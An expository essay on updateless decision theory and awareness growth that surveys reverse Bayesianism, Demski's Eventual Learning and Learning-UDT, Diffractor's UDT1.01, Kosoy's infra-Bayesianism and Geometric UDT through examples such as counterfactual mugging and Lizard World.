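All this depends on the probability Alice gives the crazy type, and the definition of open-mindedness doesn't supply it. The best-known general proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. It requires that if A and B are incompatible possibilities the agent already had in mind, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same when its awareness grows:

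P′(A)/P′(B) = P(A)/P(B),

where P is the old prior and P′ the new one. Suppose Alice had given 60 per cent to normal predictors and 40 per cent to timid ones, who always yield. If she now gives the crazy type 20 per cent, reverse Bayesianism reduces the others to 48 and 32 per cent. It doesn't tell her to choose 20 per cent, because it places no direct requirement on the probability of the new possibility. In the original game she had thought of only one type, so there was no ratio to preserve, and the rule allows any p from 0 to 1. It can't tell her whether to yield.

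The rule also gives wrong answers in some cases. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, retells a counterexample by Anna Mahtani. You are staying at your friend Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You assign probability 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to Bob. Bob is a tenant, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that Bob might share the flat with another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism keeps both "Bob" and "a tenant" as probable as "landlord". "Bob" and "a tenant" must then be equally probable, so the other tenant gets probability 0. Giving each of the three people 1/3 would be more sensible, and it would make "a tenant" twice as probable as "landlord".

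Karni and Vierø's own version avoids this result because it applies only to the most specific possibilities the agent had in mind, and "a tenant" isn't one of them. Pettigrew has another example against that version. You know nothing about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four views, as you would have if you had known of them all along. "Liberal" is now twice as probable as "conservative", although they were equally probable before.

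One could object that the two kinds of liberal are only subdivisions and shouldn't each count as much as the other views. Pettigrew replies that which political labels count as main categories is often itself political. His example still relies on dividing probability equally among labels, and someone who thinks that learning a new word gives her no evidence about how many liberals there are can keep 1/3 for each of the original views. But he only needs the equal division to be reasonable, because reverse Bayesianism rules it out.

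Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object more generally that a new possibility may affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, thinking of a predictor that likes to crash might lead Alice to ask how it could have come to like crashing. She might conclude that the same process would eliminate timid predictors, and so lower their probability relative to normal ones.

Pettigrew tries to extend six arguments for conditioning on evidence to awareness growth, with conflicting results. Some of the extended arguments place no constraint on the new probabilities, others place a very weak one, and others require the agent to keep all its old probabilities, which he finds too strict. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can plan a response to a particular new idea before having it, because making the plan requires thinking of the idea. An agent can plan for the coin landing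 tails, but Alice couldn't have planned for the moment she first thought of crazy predictors.

Pettigrew's own answer is close to the open-minded one. He thinks a person should tend to give up her old probabilities when she realises that, had she known of the new possibility at the beginning, she would have started with different ones and ended up with different opinions now. This usually affects only a few of them. Thinking of a new political label may change your opinions about Jan, but it won't change your estimate of how many white rhinos are left. Similarly, an updateless agent that thinks of a new type of opponent would normally have to revise only a small part of its policy. Pettigrew then suggests conditioning the new starting point on all the evidence to date, in which case Alice would yield to every dare. The open-mindedly updateless agents of Macé and colleagues adopt the new starting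 point without conditioning it on that evidence.

He also argues against keeping the old probabilities in some cases. Suppose you give 1/3 to each of the three views you think Jan might hold, and for each view you pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if she holds it. As long as you think she must hold one of the three, you expect the bets together to leave you exactly even. Once you realise that she might be a leftist, you can see that the bets lose you £3 if she is and gain you nothing if she isn't. A closed-minded agent would go on making such bets, because it keeps its original prior.

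### New ideas and new evidence

Under open-minded updatelessness, an agent revises its prior when it thinks of a new possibility but not when it gets new evidence, so it must be able to tell the two apart. That is already hard in Alice's case, since she thinks of the crazy type only because she has just seen the predictor do something a normal one wouldn't.

A reader of the proposal suggested that Alice could have started with a catch-all, a possibility such as "some kind of opponent I haven't thought of". Many philosophers distrust catch-alls because they think nobody can sensibly give a probability to something whose content they don't know. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that people can. Someone who has thought only of novels and poetry, but whose friend loves experimental literature, has good reason to expect that the friend's wrapped gift is neither. Physicists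 who know how many past theories have failed can reasonably doubt that any current theory is right. On her account, orthodox Bayesians already have to include a catch-all whenever the agent's list of possibilities is incomplete, because an agent that entertains a claim must also entertain its negation. Awareness growth then means drawing a new distinction within a possibility the agent already had in mind. For example, someone who first hears about short stories splits "neither a novel nor poetry" into "short stories" and "something else again".

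Suppose Alice initially gives 95 per cent to the normal type and 5 per cent to "some other kind", and plans to dare back. If a predictor dares, she can infer that he is some other kind, since a normal predictor would have yielded. This is ordinary evidence about a possibility in her prior, and an updateless agent doesn't revise its prior on such evidence. She can still split "some other kind" into "crazy" and "something else again". De Canson addresses how to describe awareness growth, which is a separate question from how the probabilities should change. If Alice keeps the total for other kinds at 5 per cent, the crazy type gets at most 5 per cent, so she still dares back and a normal predictor gains nothing by suggesting the crazy type to her.

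She might instead decide, after the dare, that "some other kind" should have had 50 per cent all along. But then she is raising the probability of something she had already considered, just after seeing strong evidence for it. An observer could hardly tell this from partial updating, and she might not be able to either. A defender of open-mindedness accepted that a catch-all could prevent some bad commitments, but replied that Alice still has to choose between her old prior and the one she would have set with the crazy type in mind. She does, but if her old prior included a catch-all, she can no longer justify the change by saying that it left out the crazy type.

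De Canson cites arguments by Maher and Mahtani that awareness growth doesn't occur or is much rarer than most of the literature assumes. If they are right, Alice had some disposition to bet on crazy predictors before she considered them, and an updateless agent that seems to be revising its prior may only be discovering the prior it already had.

### Whether the trade-off remains

Soto doesn't think open-mindedness removes the trade-off between learning and commitment. One reply to his 2024 essay, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, distinguishes between agents that know of specific reasons why staying open-minded would be harmful, for example that others would punish it, and agents that don't. If those reasons are strong enough, the open-minded criterion itself can recommend that the agent stop being open-minded, so the criterion still holds. If the agent knows of no such reasons,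 it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will do harm, so it seems reasonable to continue.

The reply defends open-mindedness as a standard for judging policies, but Soto's point is about what happens when agents apply that standard under different priors. An agent can also be between the two situations. Alice can know that opponents sometimes raise new possibilities for their own advantage, without knowing which ones they will raise. She may wonder whether to bind herself now to dare back whatever she thinks of later. The answer depends on the probability she assigns to opponents she hasn't yet thought of who would dare regardless. If it is below 1/10, she should bind herself, and if it is higher, she should keep an open mind, so her current prior determines how much she will let herself learn.

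Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent that wants to close its mind must have at least one of three kinds of reason. Staying open may take more computation. The agent may expect that staying open will leave it with beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now. Others may treat it differently if its mind is closed, for instance because a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. Macé and colleagues didn't give a rigorous account of when an agent should close its mind. They left that for later work because it requires a model of what an agent believes about the beliefs it will hold after its awareness grows.

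## Updating late, or on part of the evidence

Open-mindedness doesn't help an agent with Lizard World, because the agent had already thought of the lizards when it fixed its prior. It needs a way to let the evidence against them change what it does. But if it conditions on everything it sees, it will refuse to pay Omega when the coin lands tails. Several people have therefore proposed rules under which an agent conditions its prior on some of its evidence and plans ahead for the rest.

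### A prior that follows some way behind

Demski's 2024 essay on Lizard World sketches a criterion called Eventual Learning. Pₜ is the agent's original prior, P₀, conditioned on everything the agent has seen up to time t. At time t, the agent acts as UDT would with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) is some time no later than t. The function f must never decrease and must grow without bound, so every piece of evidence eventually enters the prior, though recent evidence may not have entered yet.

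Suppose an agent always uses the beliefs it had 100 weeks earlier, and uses P₀ for the first 100 weeks. If Omega repeats the mugging every week on a single toss, and the agent sees tails in week 1, it pays 100 times. In week 101 its prior includes the toss and gives heads a probability of zero, so it refuses from then on. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays every time, because its prior never includes that week's toss. Its prior does include older games, so it can learn from experience that Omega keeps its word.

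The delay also deals with Lizard World. The agent sees people in week 1, so from week 101 its prior no longer includes Lizard World, and it pays Omega on recently flipped coins.

The rule fails if Omega tosses a coin and waits 100 weeks before asking for the money, because the agent then refuses. The agent would also want to change its own rule. If it discounts money by 1 per cent a week, then under P₀ the game on a single toss is worth $495,000 to an agent that always pays. An agent that stops after 100 payments gets 63 per cent of that, so in week 1 it would pay up to about $181,000 to remove its stopping rule. A delay of 300 weeks would cut the loss to about $24,000, but the agent would then act for the lizards for 300 weeks.

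Demski offers Eventual Learning mainly to show how UDT can fail to learn, without committing to it as a requirement of rationality. The condition sets no particular length for the delay, so an agent with f(t) = t satisfies it even though that agent is simply updateful. Demski wants a slower rate, so that an agent that faces many muggings with independent coin flips will learn to pay.

Demski hoped that paying some of the time would get part of the benefit of updatelessness without losing too much in any one branch. Soto answered that each decision still involves a trade-off between learning and commitment. Demski thought the two views were compatible, since his own claim was about a long series of decisions.

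### Asking every later prior to agree

Demski's other criterion, Learning-UDT, is more demanding. For every n there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions are the best ones according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so the agent's eventual decisions must also be the best ones according to the original prior. One reader thought the agent only had to agree with each prior at some moment, but Demski explained that the agreement has to last once it begins.

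When a single toss settles every week's game, paying every week is best under P₀, but refusing every week is best under P₁, which is updated on seeing tails. No agent can do both in the long run. If a new coin is tossed each week, there is no conflict, because Pₙ leaves every toss after week n open, so paying on all of those tosses is best under Pₙ too.

| | One toss, payment due every week | A new toss every week |
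|---|---|---|
| Agent that keeps P₀ | Always pays | Always pays |
| Agent 100 weeks behind | Pays 100 times, then refuses | Always pays |
| Updateful agent | Always refuses | Always refuses |
| What Learning-UDT requires | Nothing satisfies it | Paying, from some week on |

Demski remarks that a completely updateful agent would count as meeting Learning-UDT. Such an agent does meet Eventual Learning, but it doesn't meet Learning-UDT as he explained it to his reader, because it refuses on every fresh coin and P₀ never approves.

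Learning-UDT is therefore largely a condition on the prior. An agent can keep the ordinary updateless rule and still meet the condition if its prior limits how long its choices in one branch can affect its rewards in another. The condition allows lizards who reward the first 50 refusals, since all the priors can agree from the 51st decision onwards, but it rules out lizards who reward every refusal for ever.

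The imaginary defender of UDT in Demski's essay finds neither criterion plausible. An agent that updates late is dynamically inconsistent and wants to rewrite itself. An agent whose prior excludes unlimited demands is deluding itself unless it has a reason to think that reality excludes them too. Demski conceded, for the time being, that reality doesn't rule out Lizard World, but he suspected that having a finite mind might be enough to limit the demands on an agent. In the mugging, the link between the branches depends on the agent's belief that Omega's simulation matches what the agent would do, and a finite agent can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time. But a single belief, such as "the lizards reward every refusal", can cover infinitely many decisions, so a finite mind may not be enough.

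He left open whether anyone can specify a prior that is rich enough to learn about many kinds of situations, including counterfactual muggings, and that also satisfies Learning-UDT.

### Letting an early calculation choose the policy

An agent can also deliberately delay updating its mathematical beliefs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that revises its probabilities for mathematical statements in stages. If distant digits of π are too hard to calculate, it learns to give each one about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. It also learns to trust its later probabilities more than its present ones.

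In a 2017 post, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski proposed letting an early stage of the inductor choose a policy for using what later stages find out. To act at stage n, the agent goes back to the probabilities of a much earlier stage f(n) and finds the policy π that maximises

E_f(n)[u | π].

It then gives that policy the results of stage n and does what the policy prescribes. In most problems, the agent at the early stage expects its later judgment to be better, so it picks a policy that amounts to "do whatever turns out to look best". It restricts its later choice only where somebody's prediction makes that worthwhile.

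In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and find out what it forecast. If it acts on that knowledge, it takes both boxes whatever the forecast was. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out that such an agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An early stage of the inductor, which hasn't yet calculated the forecast, chooses a policy of not taking the $1,000 whatever the calculation shows. If the predictor can follow that reasoning, the agent gets $1 million.

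The proposal doesn't say how early the stage should be. In the mugging on a digit of π, suppose the inductor needs 50 steps to understand Omega's offer and 1,000 steps to calculate the digit. If the agent chooses its policy at step 500, it will choose to pay. At step 2,000 it will choose to refuse, and at step 10 it could choose anything, because the earliest probabilities are nearly arbitrary. In a game whose digit takes 40 steps to calculate and whose rules take 50 steps to understand, no stage is right. The agent could pick a different stage for each problem, but it would first have to calculate how hard each problem's facts are to work out, and it has to do that calculation at some stage too.

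*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, treats policy selection as only a partial version of updatelessness and doubts that an agent can achieve the full version. The doubt came from considering a "universal inductor", a logical inductor that nobody shows any theorems. Once it has run for long enough, a universal inductor expects the true digit of π, because π has a very short description and a sequence that matches it for a long way and then departs from it needs a longer one. The inductor doesn't know that the sequence has anything to do with circles, but it has no real uncertainty left about the digit, so it refuses to pay. This happens even though an inductor that has seen no theorems might seem to be the most ignorant starting point available, and so the best one from which to choose a policy. Keeping theorems from an inductor makes it uncertain about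 which axioms are true, which is different from being uncertain about how a calculation will come out.

### Observations that nobody planned for

Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, tried to replace the arbitrary early stage with a rule for deciding which past beliefs to consult on each question. He presented the result, UDT1.01, in 2024 in a series of posts on adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power.

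Diffractor divides what an agent learns into plannable and unplanned observations. An observation is plannable if the agent can write down beforehand, in a table, what it will do in response. The readings of the walker's barometer are plannable. But to fill in the table well, the agent has to estimate things such as how likely rain is after each reading, or how much its willingness to pay would influence Omega. These estimates also affect what it does, so they are observations too, and the table has no entries for them. The agent could add entries, but filling them in would take further unplanned estimates. Because an agent can't plan its response to everything, Diffractor aims only for the agent never to do worse by thinking than it would have done by binding itself to a response that used only its plannable observations.

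#### What the affineness assumption saves

In the most general case, the chance of each new observation can depend in any way on the agent's whole policy, but Diffractor assumes that this chance is an affine function of the policy, meaning a constant plus a separate contribution from each situation the agent might face. If the agent becomes more likely to pay in one situation, the chances of observations elsewhere then change by the same amount, whatever the agent does in the other situations.

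Let A be the number of acts, O the number of possible observations and n the number of steps. The following table gives his estimates of how many numbers it takes to describe an environment, with an example for two acts, two observations and ten steps.

| What the agent keeps track of | Numbers needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of every policy on every observation | A^(Oⁿ) × Oⁿ⁺¹ | About 4 × 10³¹¹ |
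| The separate effect of each situation on every other | A × O²ⁿ⁺¹ | About 4.2 million |
| The effect of each future situation on present expected utility | Roughly A × Oⁿ | About 2,000 |

The description in the last row leaves out more detail. An agent may find that a habit of keeping secrets serves it well on the whole without knowing exactly which situations benefit, so it can track only the overall gain. Even the smallest of these descriptions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Diffractor thought that grouping similar situations might shrink it further, but he knew of no principled way to form the groups.

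Affineness also limits how much strange worlds can demand. Suppose that there are two acts, 0 and 1, and let x_b be the probability that the agent does act 1 in situation b. The probability of some later observation is then

c + Σ_b m_b · x_b,

where m_b is the influence of situation b on that observation. Compare a policy that does act 1 exactly where m_b is positive with one that does act 1 exactly where m_b is negative. The two probabilities differ by Σ_b |m_b|. Since both lie between 0 and 1, the influences can't add up to more than 1. At most 33 situations can have an influence of 3 percentage points or more on the same observation. A world that threatens the agent over every one of its choices would break this limit.

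But a threat may not be affine. Suppose the lizards pay only an agent that refuses Omega in every one of 1,000 situations. Diffractor handles such cases by taking a default policy and measuring the effect of small departures from it. If the default is to refuse everywhere, a departure in any one situation forfeits the payment, so each situation has an influence of 1 and the total is 1,000. The approximation then gives probabilities below zero for larger departures, and the limit doesn't apply. If the default is to pay everywhere, a single refusal gains nothing, and the approximation leaves out the lizards. How much control the lizards have therefore depends on what the agent already expects itself to do.

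#### How it picks an act

Even if probabilities are affine, expected utility may not be. Diffractor's example is a monster that an agent can fight for a prize worth 1 or leave alone for a safe 0.5. The monster is ready for the fight, and wins it, with the same probability p that the agent has of attacking. The agent's expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = ¼. An agent using UDT1.01 starts from its own forecast of p and asks whether attacking slightly more often would help. If so, it attacks outright, and otherwise it takes the safe option. A forecast below one quarter makes it attack and a higher forecast makes it hold back. If it is good at predicting itself, its forecasts settle near one quarter, and it attacks about a quarter of the time without tossing any coin.

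To judge whether an act would help, the agent adds up the act's effects on the future, on whether earlier events would have happened, and on other branches. It uses its present beliefs to assess effects on the future. For the other two kinds of effect, it consults the most recent earlier self that could still have made a commitment and didn't yet know how things would turn out. In the counterfactual mugging, that is the self just before the toss. A still earlier self would prefer to put off the decision until it knew more, and a later one has seen tails and no longer cares about heads. The self in the heads branch can't bind anybody in the tails branch. If Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin, there might be no fact about what a self with a different digit would have believed.

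Diffractor also adds a correction term for cases in which an earlier self expects the later one to misjudge the value of having committed early. Normally the earlier self gains by leaving the choice open, for the same reason that Good's theorem favours looking before acting. It may do better to decide at once if its opponent can see commitments but can't foresee later choices, or if it expects its later estimates to be predictably wrong.

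Because the agent adds these effects together, an earlier plan doesn't bind it absolutely. Suppose that on tails the agent discovers that it needs its last $100 for medicine, and that losing the money would be as bad as losing $50,000. At the even odds before the toss, the $10,000 prize on heads counts for $5,000 and the loss on tails counts for $25,000. The agent therefore refuses to pay, although it had earlier expected to.

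#### What Diffractor proved

His main result concerns small changes to any method that assigns algorithms to plannable situations. By the agent's own estimates, changing the method to run UDT1.01 slightly more often in one of those situations does at least as well as changing it to run any other algorithm slightly more often there.

This result doesn't cover large changes. Consider the game where an agent that forgets its first press gets $10 for pressing green twice and $5 for pressing red twice. If g is the probability of pressing green each time, the expected payoff is 10g² + 5(1 − g)². An agent that expects always to press red would lower its expected payoff by increasing g slightly, so it keeps pressing red and gets $5. Diffractor hoped that such dead ends would be rare when an agent has very many situations in which to adjust, as they seem to be in other searches of this kind, but he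 didn't prove it. He also called the assumptions behind the result concerningly strong, and he couldn't simply plug a logical inductor into UDT1.01 to supply the estimates it needs.

### Traps for agents that learn

An agent must also come to follow even a good early plan less often if it is to outgrow the ignorance it started with. Diffractor proposed a test that takes each point in the agent's history and divides the influence that its act there has on some early event by the probability of reaching that point. If the average of these ratios falls to zero over time, the agent defers to its early self on a shrinking share of occasions. He suggested proving that a design has this property. The limit on total influence doesn't quite guarantee it, because in a history that the agent thought very improbable, each ratio has a tiny denominator, so the agent might keep deferring forever.

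Both he and Demski compare conditions like this to an assumption that learning theorists make about traps, the irreversible losses that an agent can run into while learning. Suppose that one lever pays $1 a day. Another pays $2 a day in some worlds but permanently breaks the machine in others, and the agent can find out which only by pulling it. An agent that never pulls the second lever misses an extra $1 a day forever if the lever was safe, and an agent that pulls it loses $1 a day forever if it wasn't. No method of learning does as well as possible in both kinds of world. Theorists who want to prove that an agent will learn to act well therefore usually assume that it can recover from any mistake.

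For an updateful agent, a fact such as the digit of π can be a trap, because the agent can't return to its earlier uncertainty once it has calculated the digit. In unpublished results on updateless policies, Diffractor assumes that there are few such facts. For an agent that keeps its original prior, the corresponding danger is a world like Demski's, where the lizards make demands forever and the agent never gets to use what it has learned. Demski's proposal to limit those demands serves the same purpose as Diffractor's assumption.

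He assumes that the universe contains no deadly traps in order to study how updateless agents learn when conditions are favourable, and doesn't claim that the assumption is true. We can learn little from such a theorem about bargaining between agents that predict each other, because the other side may be looking for facts that would hurt the agent if it learned them.

Soto concluded from the lack of a general solution that researchers should study our actual surroundings to learn which kinds of reasoning are likely to uncover a trap and how an agent might recognise one in advance. He compared this to using past experience to predict when one is about to leave familiar ground. He noted that this research could itself uncover traps.

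### Accepting calculations and planning for observations

One of Soto's readers proposed, as a natural place to draw the line, that an agent should update on everything it works out by calculation and remain updateless about what it observes. The reader argued that such an agent never has a motive to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races end reasonably, and that it still cooperates in the Newcomb-like problems common in real life.

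Under this rule, an agent that sees a coin land tails pays Omega. If Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, whether the agent pays depends on how it learns the digit.

| How the agent learns the unfavourable digit | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| Omega announces it | This is an observation, so pay |
| The agent calculates it | This is a calculation, so refuse |
| The agent reads it from a pocket calculator | Unclear |

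The reader's first reason is too strong. Suppose the agent hasn't calculated the digit and thinks it equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. If it never does the calculation, it will take Omega's word and pay, and the game will be worth $4,950 in expectation. If it does the calculation, it will refuse whenever the digit is unfavourable, Omega will foresee this, and the game will be worth nothing. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $4,950 to avoid doing the calculation. The reader accepted that the rule does badly in worlds with many muggings of this kind, but saw no reason to expect many.

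*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes the same point. In the mugging on the millionth digit of π, the agent only has to choose whether to pay or refuse. Choosing before it knows the digit amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent that can bet on digits at all will accept. It then seems that an agent that never wants to change its own rule must keep one unchanging "logical prior" and go on paying even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The reader's rule avoids that result but gives up this kind of consistency.

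Updating only on calculations doesn't help in Lizard World, because seeing people instead of lizards is an observation. The agent goes on refusing Omega for the lizards' sake. Under Eventual Learning, the agent eventually stops refusing for that reason, but as Demski states it, Eventual Learning concerns what the agent observes and leaves open how fast the agent should update on its own calculations.

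#### Kosoy's version

Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning agents, called infra-Bayesianism, gives a more exact account of how an agent can take in an observation and still keep to its plan. Her agent doesn't settle on one probability distribution over environments. It considers a set of environments and picks the policy that does best in the worst of them. When it observes something, it keeps three things for each environment: the probability λ of getting to where it is now, a description of what happens from here on, and a number b, the expected utility that came from the branches it has now ruled out. It values a policy by

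λ · E[u from here on] + b.

The theory models counterfactual mugging with two environments, one in which Omega has forecast that the agent will pay and one in which it has forecast that the agent will refuse. It gives a mistaken forecast such a high score that the worst case is never one in which Omega is wrong. After tails, the first environment has λ = ½ and b = 5,000, because heads would have brought $10,000 with a probability of one half. The second has λ = ½ and b = 0. Paying is then worth ½ × (−100) + 5,000 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. The agent knows that the coin landed tails but pays anyway, because b still includes the value of heads. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), Kosoy said that the theory basically solves counterfactual mugging and the other problems for which people invented UDT, and that nobody had ever fully formalised UDT itself.

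The rule always agrees with the agent's original plan, so it has the same faults. For example, if a hypothesis includes lizards who reward refusals, their reward stays in b even after the agent has ruled them out.

Kosoy handles calculations with a model called Turing reinforcement learning, in which the agent can run programs on a computer and receives the results as observations. These results can change the agent's beliefs about the physical environment without any new physical evidence, and Kosoy describes mathematics as a source of secret evidence. Kosoy and Appel extend this approach in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, where hypotheses cover both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. A procedure called the bridge transform works out, roughly, which computations the universe is running.

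If Kosoy's agent starts with both values of a digit open and passes the result of its calculation through the same update, the other value stays in b, just as heads did. The agent learns the digit and can use it to answer questions about π, but it may still pay Omega. The reader's proposal differs in that its agent discards the other value completely.

#### Soto's two objections

Soto objected that there is no sharp distinction between what an agent calculates and what it observes. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates statements true by meaning alone from statements that depend on experience, and that we test our beliefs against experience together, as a web. An agent using a pocket calculator, for example, learns a mathematical truth by looking at a screen, and it trusts the result because of what it has observed about calculators. Soto granted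 that this problem might not matter in practice if all the advanced agents we care about end up classifying information in the same way.

The reader saw no vagueness, because once we specify a prior over universes and a channel for observations, anything the agent computes internally counts as calculation. Another commenter suggested that a question is one of calculation if unlimited computing power would let an agent settle it, whereas the agent would still need evidence to learn which universe it was in. The two tests disagree about the calculator, since the digit arrives through the observation channel but unlimited computing power would also have supplied it. The reader's definition is clear once the agent's boundary is fixed, but an agent that can move a calculation from its own memory to an outside machine can then choose whether it will pay.

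Soto was more worried about what other agents would do. Even if everyone agreed on the line, some might gain by crossing it, for example by committing themselves before working out what their opponents will do. He would accept the results of his own reasoning if he were very sure that nobody would exploit an opponent for doing the same. He didn't think it very likely that all superintelligences would settle on such a convention, especially if some made commitments early, while their beliefs were still far apart. But he thought it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe.

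The reader asked why it should matter if a few agents remain updateless about mathematics, and wanted a realistic bargaining case in which being one of them would be an advantage. Chicken is the simplest case, because a driver who yields when she works out that her opponent will dare gives him a reason to dare. The reader was willing to give up some value in such cases, and suggested that an agent could often protect itself by making a commitment or building another agent to act for it. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose that commitment before it had thought much about anything, so it might choose badly.

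## Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent that updates late still acts for the lizards until the delay runs out. Another approach is to change how the agent combines the hypotheses in its prior. Under the updateless formula, a hypothesis with a tiny probability can determine the agent's choice if the reward it describes is large enough. Demski's 2024 essay on Lizard World, which has also appeared as *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, reports a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor for preventing this. The agent treats its hypotheses as parties to a bargain and looks for a policy that would be a fair deal between them.

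The usual formula for a fair deal comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Nash's solution considers only deals that leave every party at least as well off as its fallback, and picks the one that maximises

Π_i (u_i(x) − d_i),

the product of the parties' gains, where u_i(x) is the utility of outcome x to party i and d_i is the utility of its fallback. Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree on a division. Otherwise Ann gets $20 from somewhere else and Ben gets nothing. If Ann's share is a, the product is (a − 20)(100 − a), which is greatest when a is 60. Ann gets $60 and Ben $40, so each gains $40.

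Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a thousand would multiply every product by a thousand, so the same division would still have the largest product. A hypothesis therefore gains no influence by describing a larger reward, whereas in an expected value calculation, a reward a thousand times larger would give it a thousand times as much influence.

### Five offers on one toss

In Demski's example, Omega makes the counterfactual mugging offer five times on a single coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. The bargaining parties are the heads branch and the tails branch, and each ends up with nothing if bargaining fails.

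| Offers accepted | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product | Average wealth under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

The bargaining agent accepts only the first two offers, because each further $100 is a larger share of the money left in the tails branch. An agent that follows UDT maximizes the average in the last column, so it accepts all five offers, each of which adds $4,950. A bargaining agent that started with $1,000 would also accept all five.

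A commenter asked why the case needed repeated offers instead of a single one with higher stakes, and Demski replied that the bargaining idea has nothing to do with repetition. He also thought the case supported his feeling that repeated muggings on one coin are less tempting than muggings on separate coins, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. If Omega tosses a new coin for each offer and the agent must decide in advance how many to accept, the bargaining parties are the 32 ways five coins can land. The product is then greatest when the agent accepts four offers, because most branches include at least one win.

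The agent's choice can still be described as maximising expected value, but under a prior in which the coin isn't fair. To justify stopping at two acceptances, the prior has to give heads a probability of exactly 1 in 101, which makes the agent indifferent between paying and refusing. Every row of the table is then equally good, so this prior permits accepting twice but doesn't favour it over the other options.

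The result also depends on the fallback of $0. If the fallback were to refuse every offer, both branches would have $500 without a deal, and any acceptance would leave the tails branch with less, so the bargaining agent would refuse all five. Demski admitted that a bargain is hard to apply to the mugging directly, because the branch that pays gets nothing in return and has no reason of its own to make a deal. He could only "vaguely imagine" that paying sometimes might be part of a larger bargain, and he left a sensible version of the idea as an open problem.

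### The 2025 proposal

*Geometric UDT* supplies a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H_1, H_2 and so on, and takes as its fallback π_b the policy that an updateful agent would follow. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

Π_i [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)].

Each factor is the amount by which the policy improves on updateful behaviour if that hypothesis is true. Demski took the name from Garrabrant's work on "geometric rationality", though he calls the connection a bit weak. He says his agent, unlike Garrabrant's, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility.

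Demski leaves open which updateful policy should be the fallback. One candidate always takes the act with the highest expected utility under the posterior. Another is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by posterior probability, and acts as if it were true. If the evidence has raised the probability of one hypothesis to 60 per cent, the first policy may act on that hypothesis every time, while Thompson sampling acts on it six times in ten. Both policies give a hypothesis more influence over the agent's actions as the evidence for it grows.

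The rule was designed for an example in which a machine doesn't yet know whether people value rainbows or puppies. Under each hypothesis, what the machine makes in the other world also counts. With ordinary UDT, the machine always makes rainbows. The fallback is to find out what people value and make it, which is worth 100 under the first hypothesis and 90 under the second. The rule excludes always making rainbows because that would be worth 0 under the second hypothesis instead of 90. No other policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, so the machine can find out what people value and make it.

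The rule doesn't require this, however. Making rainbows for people who value puppies, and puppies for people who value rainbows, also scores 100 and 90, because both worlds count equally under each hypothesis. Tossing a coin and filling both worlds with whichever thing comes up gives the same scores. The ties disappear if each hypothesis puts even slightly more weight on its own world.

#### A case with something to trade

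In that example, one hypothesis can gain only if the other loses. Suppose instead that each world has mountains and meadows. If people value rainbows, covering a world's mountains with them is worth 80 and covering its meadows is worth 40. If people value puppies, filling the mountains with puppies is worth 10 and filling the meadows is worth 30. The hypotheses are equally likely, and under each, outcomes in both worlds still count in full.

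| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out and make only what people value (fallback) | 120 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Make only rainbows in both worlds | 240 | 0 | 120 | Excluded |
| Make only puppies in both worlds | 0 | 80 | 40 | Excluded |
| Rainbows on mountains and puppies on meadows in both worlds | 160 | 60 | 110 | 40 × 20 = 800 |

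UDT chooses the policy with the highest average and makes only rainbows. Geometric UDT divides the land. As with UDT, the machine ignores what it learns about people, but its policy now beats the updateful fallback under both hypotheses. If the value under each hypothesis included only that hypothesis's own world, dividing the land would be worth 80 and 30, less than the fallback in both cases, so the machine would find out what people value and make only that.

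An ordinary updateless agent would also divide the land if its prior gave rainbows a probability between 1/9 and 3/7. Demski generalises this using theorems under which any policy that can't be improved for one hypothesis without harming another maximises expected utility for some prior. He calls that prior the fair prior, and calls the agent's original prior, here one half, the honest prior. An agent that follows the honest prior can neglect the true hypothesis entirely, however strong the evidence for it, and Demski's rule is meant to prevent this.

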